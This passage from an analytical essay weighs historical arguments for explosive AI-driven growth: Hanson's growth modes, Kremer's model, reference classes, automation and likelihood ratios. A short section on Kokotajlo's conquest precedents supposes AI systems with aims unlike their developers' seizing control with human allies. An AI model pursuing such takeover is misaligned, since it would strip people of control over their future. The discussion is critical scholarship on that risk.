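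The test also favours a different model from the one behind Hanson's best-known forecast, a doubling time of about two weeks. That forecast comes from the blend, which predicted only 22-fold growth. The sum of exponentials, which passed the test, gave four possible values for the next doubling time, from two and a half weeks to four years.

Hanson's method for dating the next mode also produced some dates that have passed. He assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as one of the modes before it. The sum of exponentials then gave 1963, 2032 or 2066. The blend gave 1976 or 1996, or 2072 if he used the growth of animal brains as the guide. Hanson was writing in 2000, so the three earliest dates were not predictions. They show that industry had already lasted for more doublings than some earlier modes. When he counted doublings of the leading sector instead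 of the whole economy, he got 2067, 2075 or 2120.

The missed dates are only weak evidence against the blend, because if the lengths of three modes are random draws from the same distribution, the third has a one in three chance of being the longest. The greater concern is that the predicted dates shift by up to a century depending on which quantity the forecaster holds constant, and the historical record does not show which choice is right.

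Growth since Hanson's paper is a fairer test of his models than forecasts made after the event. His two models imply growth of 4.6 and 5.5 per cent a year for 2020, but actual growth was about 3.6 per cent a year over the preceding two decades. Some of this gap arises because official figures allow less for new goods than the series he used. Roodman's curve also overestimates growth, by a wider margin.

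### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper explained why such failures are possible. He distinguished laws, which state what happens whenever certain conditions hold, from trends, which occur at a particular time and place and last only as long as the conditions that produced them. He used population growth as an example, and warned that a trend that had continued for hundreds or thousands of years might change within a decade. The doomsday equation appeared in 1960, and population growth peaked in 1964.

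Readers could not have predicted the break in the trend from the standard errors in the 1960 paper. The fitted exponent was 0.990 with a standard error of 0.009, which measures how precisely the data determine the exponent if the process stays the same. It does not account for a change in the process, so a hundred more estimates from before 1960 would have reduced the error without improving the forecast.

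Birchenall gives an earlier example of the same mistake. Someone in 200 BC who extended the growth of the first farming societies would have expected world population to reach its present size by about AD 1000. Von Foerster's imaginary forecasters did better, but all three lived within the two thousand years that his curve already fitted. Extending a decline is no safer, and Birchenall ends his essay with a parody in which the world's population shrinks like Japan's, by 0.77 per cent a year, until nobody is left.

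Popper thought that if a law and a list of conditions explain a trend, it is reasonable to expect the trend to continue while those conditions hold. Kremer offered such an explanation. The closest thing to a law in it is that any number of people can use the same idea, so more inventors benefit everyone. One of its conditions was that extra output led to extra people. That condition had failed by the time he published in 1993, and Hanson notes that Kremer and other recent modellers had added corrections for the slowdown. A correction can make a curve fit again, but a forecaster still needs to know which conditions will hold in future.

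### Whether machines would restore the loop

The main reply, from Davidson, is that AI systems able to do research would restore the broken loop, because a richer economy can build more of them. The number of children people choose to have would no longer limit the number of researchers. AI Impacts is unsure whether past acceleration depended on the number of people or the size of the economy, but similarly notes that the distinction might matter less once machines can replace human labour.

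| Link in the loop | With human researchers | With machine researchers |
|---|---|---|
| More researchers produce more ideas | Seems to have weakened | Requires AI that can do the whole of research, and enough ideas left to find |
| More ideas raise output | Still works | Should work, unless tasks that only people can do hold it back |
| More output supports more researchers | Broken by the demographic transition | Works if firms can keep buying more chips and electricity |

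A small extension of Kremer's model shows what the reply requires. Let r be the percentage by which the number of researchers must rise, for each 1 per cent improvement in technology, to keep technology improving at the same rate. If discoveries get harder, r is large. Let m be the percentage by which output eventually rises for each 1 per cent improvement in technology. In a Malthusian economy m is 1 divided by the share of output that goes to land. The same formula applies to machines if firms keep building them until one more would only just pay for itself, with natural resources in place of land. If machines do all the work, and their number rises in step with output, the exponent in the growth equation is

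B = 1 − r/m

Growth accelerates if r is less than m, because each improvement then supports more researchers than the next one requires. Kremer's two models are special cases: the first has r = 0 and B = 1, and the second has r = 1 and m = 3, so B = 2/3.

| Extra researchers needed (r) | B if resources take a third of output (m = 3) | B if resources take a tenth of output (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
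| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.4 |

With r = 3, growth is only exponential in one column but goes to infinity in the other. Replacing people with machines therefore does not guarantee explosive growth. The outcome also depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much production relies on things nobody can manufacture, such as land and minerals.

The formula assumes complete automation, but even a small remaining need for human work would limit how much research could speed up. If people still had to do a tenth of the work in every research project, one step after another, and machines did the rest instantly, research would go only ten times as fast, however many machines the economy built. If people had to do only a hundredth of the work, it would go a hundred times as fast. Such a speedup could bring very fast growth for a time, but the number of people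 would eventually become the limit again.

Deep history provides little evidence about any of these quantities. Population figures from 3000 BC contain no information about the price of chips or about whether AI systems can carry out research without people, which researchers now measure directly. The figures might help to estimate r, but farmers improving their seed by trial and error may be a poor guide to research in laboratories. The case for a restored loop therefore rests on growth theory and facts about AI.

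History gives Kremer's mechanism some support. Growth in both population and output stopped accelerating at roughly the time the link between output and people was breaking, as the theory requires. Continued acceleration after birth rates fell would have been strong evidence against it. However, other explanations also fit the timing, including discoveries becoming harder to make and the end of postwar catch-up growth, and a single break isn't enough to tell them apart.

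The model also casts doubt on the expectation that the steady growth of the last century will continue. Part of that growth came from employing a rising share of people in research, and that share can't rise forever. The United Nations projects that world population could be shrinking slightly by 2100. If the number of researchers stops growing, machines do not replace them, and r is 3, technology that improves by 1 per cent a year today would improve by only 0.25 per cent a year after a century.

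## Which past events machine intelligence resembles

The sixth premise puts machine intelligence in the same reference class as the farming and industrial revolutions. But machine intelligence also has something in common with electricity, with the cranes that replaced dockworkers, and with the first humans. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and the forecast depends on which one is used.

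An insurer estimating how long a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live could compare him with smokers, who die younger than average, or with marathon runners, who die older. She can resolve this by collecting records of 50-year-old smokers who run marathons. A forecaster of machine intelligence can't narrow the comparison group in this way, because the narrowest group contains no past events.

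*The Outside View's Domain*, a 2008 dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how badly arguments over comparisons can fail. Plato reasons that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. His opponent replies that a burned-out candle doesn't light itself again the next day. Each can call his own comparison self-evident, and neither can convince the other.

Yudkowsky accepts that statistics from past cases work well when many people have attempted the same kind of task. People who plan a textbook chapter by chapter finish far later than they expect, and would do better to ask how long other textbooks took. The engineers who first landed people on the Moon had no statistics from earlier landings, but they knew how each part of the spacecraft would behave. Forecasters of machine intelligence have neither a record of similar cases nor that kind of detailed knowledge. In a 2005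 email, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky had also warned that people who must choose the relevant cases themselves tend to recall the ones that suit their thesis.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on farming and industry

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson started from four past transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He inferred that the next transition might already be overdue and would take a few years at most.

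Yudkowsky, in *The Weak Inside View*, objected to extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. At one doubling every 18 months, chips become about 100 times as powerful in ten years. But that trend came from engineers thinking at human speed. If machines did the engineering and thought a million times as fast, they would do 10 million years of engineering work in ten years, and Yudkowsky thought it absurd to expect chips to improve only a hundredfold in that time. He claimed to know only that progress should speed up, not by how much.

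One commenter on *The Weak Inside View* answered that computers were already doing more of the design work with each generation of chips, but the doubling time had not shortened. Each generation was also harder to design, so the extra help only kept progress at the same pace. This is a good reason to doubt that more machine help always means faster progress. It is weaker evidence about machines that do all the work, since human engineers still had to do their part at human speed.

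Yudkowsky thought that AI able to improve its own design would be an event without precedent. His best example of an earlier one is the first molecule that copied itself. Before it, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes, since a star that burned for a long time did not make the next star burn longer. Someone who had watched the universe for the nine billion years before that molecule would have seen nothing like it, but someone who understood chemistry could in principle have worked out what would follow. Yudkowsky admitted that he would probably not have foreseen that it would lead to birds and squirrels. The example shows that past cases can fail to predict what a new cause will do, but not that people who reason about causes would predict it better.

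Hanson replied that every useful comparison ignores some details. For example, a hammer and a mask of the same colour are alike to someone decorating a wall, but not to someone packing a toolbox. To forecast growth, he wanted to compare events by the features that growth economists had found important over decades of research, and he thought that humans, farming and industry were alike in those features. He had acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum that such a theory is less testable than one in physics, but said that economists often say useful things about unprecedented situations.

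In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky answered that using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and AI nearly settles the question in advance. He asked whether Hanson had really grouped these events because growth sped up after each one. If so, Hanson had chosen his cases by their outcome, and nobody can know whether machine intelligence belongs in such a class until it arrives. Hanson replied that the class came from theories of growth and was not an arbitrary list. Those theories might give a reason to include machine intelligence, but that reason would not come from the four transitions.

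Hanson was less sure of the series than his forecast suggests, putting the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether a single hand-written program would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this a chance of less than 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky would give it more than 10 per cent.

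The economic researcher Tamay Besiroglu uses the same class more modestly in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the last century, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu argues that farming and industry make another acceleration plausible enough to deserve serious study. Clancy agrees, but points out that economists don't usually attribute any of the earlier accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent if AI comes to do most human work, while Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 per cent.

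### Electricity and the computer

Clancy prefers to compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use and build on. Like them, AI is useful almost everywhere. Electricity, modern chemistry and the computer each transformed daily life, yet it is hard to tell from American growth figures when any of them arrived.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They compare AI to the electrification of factories. A steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through a shaft and belts, and many owners at first replaced it with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. This took about four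 decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly and its economic effects to take decades as well, because firms, workers and laws have to change first.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), reach a very different forecast by looking at the growth of research effort. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. They argue that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

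The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, since inventors could make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years and factories could still take another forty to use them. The main disagreement is about why adoption takes so long. Suppose that 30 of the 40 years of factory electrification went to planning, training and learning from mistakes, and 10 to construction and waiting for old equipment to wear out. If AI made the planning, training and learning ten times as fast, a similar change would take 13 years. If the proportions were reversed, it would take 31. The main reason to doubt that machine intelligence belongs with electricity is that it might be able to redesign factories itself, which electricity could not do.

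The claim that electricity had little effect on growth depends on how economists measure growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year. By the time it reaches 200, growth has slowed from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If a new technology then doubles the yearly gain to 4, growth only returns to 2 per cent. An economist who compared the percentage rates at the start and end could conclude that the technology had little effect.

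On Philippon's measure, American productivity growth changed pace only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread widely. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore expects AI to speed up growth considerably for a time, but doubts that growth will ever stay at 30 per cent a year. It uses the same historical example as Clancy, but forecasts growth faster than Clancy's long steady trend and slower than explosive growth.

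### Machines that replaced workers

Machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries. Cranes and containers replaced dockworkers, robots replaced assembly-line workers, and electronic computers replaced people who calculated by hand. Most economists who rely on these cases expect AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, as earlier machines did, while growth stays near its usual rate.

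Clancy explains the steady growth with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, invention requires many tasks, all of them necessary, and each task takes 1 per cent more hours every year because discoveries get harder. Each year machines also take over 1 per cent of the tasks that people still do, and the displaced workers help with the rest. The extra workers exactly offset the extra difficulty, so growth stays at 2 per cent.

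The same model gives explosive growth if automation is fast enough. If machines took over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and did them instantly, the pace of invention would rise by about 10 per cent a year. Invention would be ten times as fast after 24 years, when people would still be doing about 8 per cent of the tasks. With automation at 3 per cent a year, the same increase would take 112 years. The history of automation is therefore a good guide to the effects of AI only if AI takes over tasks about as fast as earlier machines did.

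Besiroglu expects AI to automate work much faster than past machines did. Past machines automated small parts of a process, and engineers had to invent each one and firms had to reorganise around it. AI that could do anything a person can do might take over many tasks at once, and firms could increase its supply by buying more chips. He also thinks Clancy's model overstates the effect of bottlenecks. In that model, automating three quarters of the tasks makes invention four times as fast. Besiroglu thinks a very large supply of machine work could partly make up for scarce human work, and that output might rise 10- to 100-fold even if people still had to do a quarter of the tasks.

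The important difference for jobs is that displaced workers used to have other work to go to. If machines can also do the new jobs, no group of people in the earlier waves faced a similar situation. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested a comparison with horses, which kept their place in farming and transport through a century of steam engines until motor vehicles replaced them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

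Unlike horses, people are also customers, and they may prefer to buy from other people. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington, DC, earned $17.47 an hour before tips, because the city is rich enough to pay for human service. This supports the view that some human work would survive full automation, but it doesn't show how many people that work could employ, or whether customers would still prefer human service if machines were much cheaper and better.

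### Humans and chimpanzees

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people now decide whether chimpanzees survive. Yudkowsky has used this comparison to argue that machines somewhat more intelligent than people could gain great power over people. Others use it to forecast a sudden increase in machines' abilities.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that humans' power over chimpanzees is a single case. Other pairs of animals don't follow the pattern. For example, chimpanzees seem to be more intelligent than baboons, but baboons are far more numerous and live across much more of Africa. Intelligence clearly gave humans enormous power, but there is no general rule that the more intelligent of two species controls the other.

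A second objection is that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's argument that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on the abilities that give humans their advantage. Evolution selected chimpanzees for finding food, climbing and getting along with other chimpanzees. Once it began to favor tool-making and learning from others, those abilities could improve greatly and quickly, because evolution had not selected for them before.

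If a company trains a program only on chess for ten years and then switches to law, the program's legal ability will rise very quickly in the first month. A company that has trained its program on law from the start will see no such leap. AI developers want their systems to be useful now, so they are more like the second company, and Christiano expects them to make the easy improvements as they go.

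The discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts, in reply to Christiano, that such changes probably existed, since humans did evolve. The disagreement is over whether AI developers would overlook similar ones. Evolution always rewarded survival and reproduction, and technology eventually helped humans enormously with both, but evolution still took hundreds of millions of years to find it. Developers always want profit, and they could also miss an important ability for a long time. Christiano answers that developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead. His argument is therefore stronger for abilities that developers already measure than for those nobody has thought to test.

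The third objection is that brains don't explain the speed of the change. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, and for about 94 per cent of that time everyone lived by foraging. Brains did not grow noticeably when people took up farming or built factories. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mainly to culture, meaning the skills and knowledge that people learn from one another. One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. All its men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations, because they lacked the techniques that the Inuit had inherited and couldn't invent them in time.

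Yudkowsky also gives culture a large role. He writes that what a cat learns is lost when it dies, while people pass on skills through language and writing. A small calculation shows how this could produce a sudden change. If each generation discovers 10 useful techniques and keeps a fixed share of those it inherits, the number known eventually settles at 10 divided by the share lost.

| Share of inherited techniques kept | Techniques known in the long run |
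|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |

If better memory or speech raised the share of knowledge a group passes on to each generation from 90 to 99 per cent, the group would eventually have ten times as much knowledge, even if no individual became better at discovering things. A small change in the human brain could have had this effect, but that would not show that a small improvement to any mind greatly increases its power.

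AI systems already learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they will not repeat the gain humans made by acquiring culture. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* uses a related point to dispute a popular forecast that AI training will produce a system that gains abilities far faster than training can add them. The forecast is based on evolution, which produced human minds that then improved far faster than evolution could improve them. Pope thinks humans improved so quickly because culture preserved what each generation learned, which had previously been lost, and that AI training has no similar loss to prevent. Machines may still share knowledge much better than people do, since engineers can copy a trained system exactly and run thousands of copies. This could also lead to rapid change, but the argument relies on the properties of computers and doesn't need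 the comparison with human evolution.

### Meetings between unequal societies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses European conquests to argue that a small group with better technology and more experience can gain control of a much larger society within a few years, even if it is not stronger than everyone else combined. His third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized Hormuz, Goa and Malacca for Portugal in the early sixteenth century. This case matters because epidemics had weakened the Aztecs and the Incas but not the people of these ports.

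The comparison with the conquests is relevant if AI systems come to have better technology than people and different aims. But the conquerors arrived with aims they had formed elsewhere, whereas developers build AI systems and try to shape what those systems will do. The conquests also depended on local allies, and AI systems might find human allies too, but people could refuse to help them.

The class also contains very different outcomes. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but Japan stayed independent and industrialised within a few decades. Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army in 1896. The cases in this class show that losing control is possible, but they don't show how likely it is, and they provide no forecast of economic growth.

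### Choosing between the classes

| Class | Forecast | What machine intelligence shares | What it lacks or adds | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industrial revolutions | World output doubles in weeks to a few years | May greatly increase the supply of inventors | People did the inventing and most of the other work in both earlier changes | Hanson, Besiroglu |
| General-purpose technologies | Growth near its usual rate or faster for a time, with effects spread over decades | Useful in almost every industry | May be able to carry out its own adoption | Narayanan and Kapoor, Clancy, Foundation for American Innovation |
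| Rise of humans among apes | A sudden leap in ability and power | May surpass the most capable existing minds | Developers aim for useful abilities, and AI starts with human culture | Yudkowsky |
| Unequal societies | The weaker side may lose control within years | A possible gap in technology between groups with different aims | People build AI systems and try to set their aims | Kokotajlo |
| Automation | Some jobs disappear, others appear, and growth stays steady | Machines take over people's tasks | May leave displaced workers no other tasks | Clancy, Foundation for American Innovation |

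A forecaster can't average these forecasts, since two are mainly about growth, two are about power and one is also about jobs. Some could come true together; for example, world output could double every month while people lost control of it.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about AI depend more on views of history than on technical knowledge. They distinguish transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, from skeptics, who doubt it. They say the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how much of the past is relevant to a forecast, and whether technology will accelerate, advance steadily or stagnate.

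Both camps have made bad forecasts by choosing a pattern and extending it. The American historian Henry Adams started with the doubling of coal production, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded in 1909 that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025. Modis, a sceptic, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. US internet use has since reached about 92 per cent.

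Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have more to prove, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. This is fair to those who call the change inevitable, but less fair to forecasters like Besiroglu, who claim only that explosive growth is probable if machines can do nearly all human work. These forecasters don't have to show that a machine is truly intelligent, since a machine that designs a better battery has the same economic effect either way. Their claim also doesn't depend on technology having followed one exponential curve throughout history. Anyone who forecasts 2 per cent growth for another century also has to answer the second and third questions.

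### Matching by mechanism

One solution is to compare events by their causes. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Whence Your Abstractions?* with the death of Socrates. We can predict that hemlock will kill him because it has killed other people. Even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock before, we could predict it from chemistry, by knowing that a poison in hemlock stops nerves from controlling muscles.

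Similarly, Besiroglu argues that AI could add artificial researchers to Kremer's loop, much as farming added human ones. Electricity and the computer did not replace human labour completely, so they did not add researchers in this way. A forecaster therefore has a reason to group machine intelligence with farming, and to leave out electricity, without knowing what happened to growth after each.

However, industry fits the mechanism less well than farming, because fossil fuels and organised research also drove industrial growth, and higher output later stopped leading to population growth. A forecaster who leaves industry out has only farming left, and one case cannot show how much growth rates vary. If she keeps industry in because growth sped up, she is again choosing cases by their outcome.

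People can also disagree about which mechanism matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasise the supply of researchers, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how fast organisations change. Such a disagreement is easier to investigate than one about which past event machine intelligence resembles, because researchers can measure how many tasks machines take over each year and how much of the delay in using a new tool comes from work that machines could do. Both mechanisms can also operate at once, with the slower one limiting the other.

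Yudkowsky wondered in 2008 how such reasoning had performed when it conflicted with a trend, and couldn't think of a historical test. The doomsday equation of 1960 provides one, though the result was mixed. Human fertility is limited, so the equation's population curve had to fail eventually, but before it failed it was more accurate than many professional projections.

Malthus also reasoned from causes, and his theory described most of earlier history well, but he published it just before new causes made it wrong. People who reason about mechanisms can miss a new cause as easily as people who extend trends. Comparing mechanisms gives better reasons for a forecast than comparing appearances, but the forecast then depends on whether the mechanism is complete, and the past cases are mainly illustrations.

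### What a growth forecast leaves out

Even if Hanson were right about growth, his forecast wouldn't show whether people would be better off. Suppose the world produces 100 units and people who live on wages receive 60 of them. If output rises tenfold while their share falls to 5 per cent, they receive 50 units and are poorer than before.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale in Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Most of the gain went to profits. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by a further 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The ratio of wages to output per worker fell by 23 per cent in the first period, and in 1900 it was still 10 per cent below its 1780 level. Other historians, using different price data,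 find faster wage growth in the early decades, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Wages eventually caught up, but the first period lasted 60 years, longer than most people's working lives. It's also unclear how long such a delay would last in a much faster economy. If output per worker doubled every month, it would rise by 46 per cent in about 16 days, so the delay would be trivial if wages catch up after a certain amount of growth. It would be disastrous if they catch up only after people have learned new skills, formed unions and changed laws, which takes years however fast the economy grows. Wages in Victorian Britain also rose while employers still needed workers, and employers who can use machines for everything may not need them.

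Farming gives a similar warning, since it greatly increased total output while people, judging by the skeletons De Long cited, became shorter.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that growth and incomes can't separate so completely, because somebody has to buy what the machines produce. If owners spent everything on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast of endless growth without customers, but the customers don't have to be workers. A few wealthy owners or governments could spend the money on themselves, weapons or space travel, and all of that spending would count towards gross world product.

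Growth figures also leave out who controls the technology. Hanson expected the next growth mode to come from emulations, which are working copies of human brains on computers. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman replied that this technology would make ordinary people a weak and tiny minority, unable to earn more than a subsistence wage without subsidies. He thought governments would not leave it to private firms, just as they would not let private citizens own nuclear missiles. He also argued that states able to disarm all their rivals safely would tend to do so, and he wanted treaties with inspections to prevent an arms race.

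Hanson answered that emulations would displace their competitors by costing less, as most new technologies do, and that firms and countries would adopt them because it was profitable. He thought extinction was a serious worry only if one assumed there would be a war, and wars had become rarer. The two men disagreed about what powerful groups do when they no longer need weaker ones, so both could accept the same growth rate.

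Growth in world population can hide the destruction of whole peoples. In Kremer's table, world population grew by 28 per cent between 1500 and 1600, while disease and conquest killed most of the people of Mexico and Peru.

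## How far a weak historical argument should move a forecast

Suppose most of the objections are right. The ancient figures are partly guesswork, several curves fit them, and two or three accelerations are too few to show how large another would be. Even so, the world economy grows many times faster now than it did before 1500, and a forecaster still has to decide how much that fact should change the probability of explosive growth this century.

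### From evidence to probability

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a forecast. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the forecast is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the forecast is wrong. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to change the forecast.

A forecaster applies the ratio by writing the starting probability as odds and multiplying the odds by the ratio. A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth this century is odds of 1 to 9. If the historical record is 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't, the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the probability 1.5/10.5, or 14 per cent. If the record is 10 times as likely, the odds become 10 to 9 and the probability 53 per cent.

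| Starting probability | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

Doubts about the data quickly lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose an accurate record would show accelerating growth with a probability of 80 per cent if an explosion were coming and 8 per cent if not, a ratio of 10. But the record may instead reflect what its compilers expected to find, and it would then show acceleration with a probability of 80 per cent either way, a ratio of 1.

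| Chance that the record is accurate | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 53% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 37% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 13% |

A one in ten chance that the figures merely reflect expectations nearly halves the ratio. McEvedy and Jones chose their population estimate for AD 1 partly to fit a rising curve, so one of the lower rows seems right for growth before 1500. The acceleration since 1500 is certain, but the forecaster probably knew about the Industrial Revolution when she settled on 10 per cent, and if so that figure already reflects it.

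When several studies agree, it is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Three independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise a probability of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. But Hanson, as Roodman notes, relied mainly on De Long's output figures, and De Long calculated those from Kremer's population table. If the studies rest on the same guesses, their combined ratio stays close to 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 14 per cent.

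### Predicting an explosion and answering a sceptic

A sceptic might reason that growth has been steady for as long as anyone can remember, that 30 per cent growth would be unprecedented, and that its probability is therefore at most 1 in 10,000. Someone who starts there needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to reach even odds, compared with a ratio of 9 for someone who starts at 10 per cent. The forecast therefore depends largely on the starting probability, and history is most useful for setting it.

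Davidson, using Roodman's output series, estimates that world economic growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400, and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first two dates are doubtful, but the growth rate has clearly multiplied since the Middle Ages. There is therefore a rough precedent for another tenfold rise, though not for the 30 per cent annual growth that would result.

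This answers the sceptic's argument but doesn't give a better number. Someone who learns that the estimate of 1 in 10,000 was badly justified hasn't learned whether the right figure is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

Using the same dates for prediction requires much more of them. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, roughly 13 times as fast. If the third had sped up by the same factor, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 per cent in the 1940s.

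### What four forecasters fall back on

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano says his "maybe, maybe not" mainly leads him to look at what is actually happening in technology. It also leads him to give little weight to the argument that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't. He grants that decades of slow growth should raise the probability of stagnation.

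"Maybe, maybe not" could mean a probability of 5 per cent or 60 per cent. Garfinkel also has a general reason to lean towards "not". When a quantity's growth rate has recently risen a lot, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits. But he suspects that extending the hyperbola usually gives bad predictions, because such quantities have more often gone through a single change. Christiano can accept this, because he uses history only to keep the question open.

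On Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers what would follow if better data showed separate growth modes instead of continuous acceleration. He thinks his arguments would be somewhat weaker but his conclusions "would still look about right", because most growth models predict an explosion after full automation whatever happened in the past. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) similarly say in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that they would still find the argument from growth theory persuasive if their preferred model turned out to be a poor account of economic history.

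If losing the historical evidence would lower Karnofsky's confidence only a little, the evidence can't have raised it by much. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, for example, someone at 50 per cent would drop to 40 per cent without the evidence. Readers who found the long growth curve the most convincing part of his case should lower their estimates further than he would.

Most of the weight then falls on theory, which depends on quantities that people can study today. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, which assumes no technological progress at all, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

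c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that people invest. From an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000. Investing 20 per cent of output is then enough, and many countries have managed that. If the true cost is ten times as high, people would have to invest everything they produce. Cheaper hardware would help, but the population of the world in 5000 BC has no bearing on the answer. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and say that high confidence is not warranted.

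Davidson falls back on the argument from ignorance, which infers from unexplained rises in the past that growth could rise again. He adds that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule this out, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose accelerations happen at random, with some average time between them:

| Average time between accelerations | Chance of none in 120 years | Chance of at least one by 2100 |
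|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 9% | 77% |
| 200 years | 55% | 31% |
| 1,000 years | 89% | 7% |
| 5,000 years | 98% | 1.5% |

Steady growth since 1900 is good evidence against the first row but hardly helps to choose among the others. The argument from ignorance doesn't help either, because its result depends on whether the forecaster counts years or doublings of output. Two accelerations in about 10,000 years give a chance of 1.5 per cent by 2100, as in the last row. Christiano recommends counting doublings, and there have been two accelerations in about 15 of those. At 3 per cent growth the economy will double about three more times by 2100, which gives a chance of about 34 per cent. Garfinkel's estimate that another jump is more likely than not doesn't specify a date. At one acceleration per 5,000 years, the chance passes 50 per cent only after about 3,500 years.

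Roodman's fitted model implies a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. This figure allows for random shocks and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. If a forecaster gives the model a 5 per cent chance of being right, it contributes about 5 percentage points to their probability of an explosion. It would contribute almost as much if it implied a 1 in 100 chance that output never explodes.

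In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman draws a more modest conclusion from his model. He argues that adding even a little of it to a conventional forecast greatly raises the odds of extreme outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 99 per cent chance to sixfold growth in output by 2100, or about 2.5 per cent a year, and a 1 per cent chance to millionfold growth. Her median forecast is still sixfold growth, but her average is about 10,000-fold. The average outcome in Roodman's model is infinite, so giving the model any weight at all makes the combined average infinite too.

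An argument that works at any weight doesn't depend on how good the evidence is. A made-up curve would have the same effect if it reached infinity. Physical limits make the evidence matter again. If output can't grow more than a millionfold, a weight of one in a million adds only 1 to the average of 6. A forecaster who takes extreme outcomes seriously must also include bad ones. Roodman lists nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and climate change among the shocks that could shrink the economy.

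### The same objections to steady growth

Output per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, doubling between three and four times. Forecasters who expect this to continue have much better data than deep history provides, but they too have only one history. The trend is most striking in the United States, which economists usually take to represent the frontier. Davidson finds it less striking in England and Western Europe. Relying on the United States is a mild case of choosing an example by its outcome, because it is the country that stayed in front.

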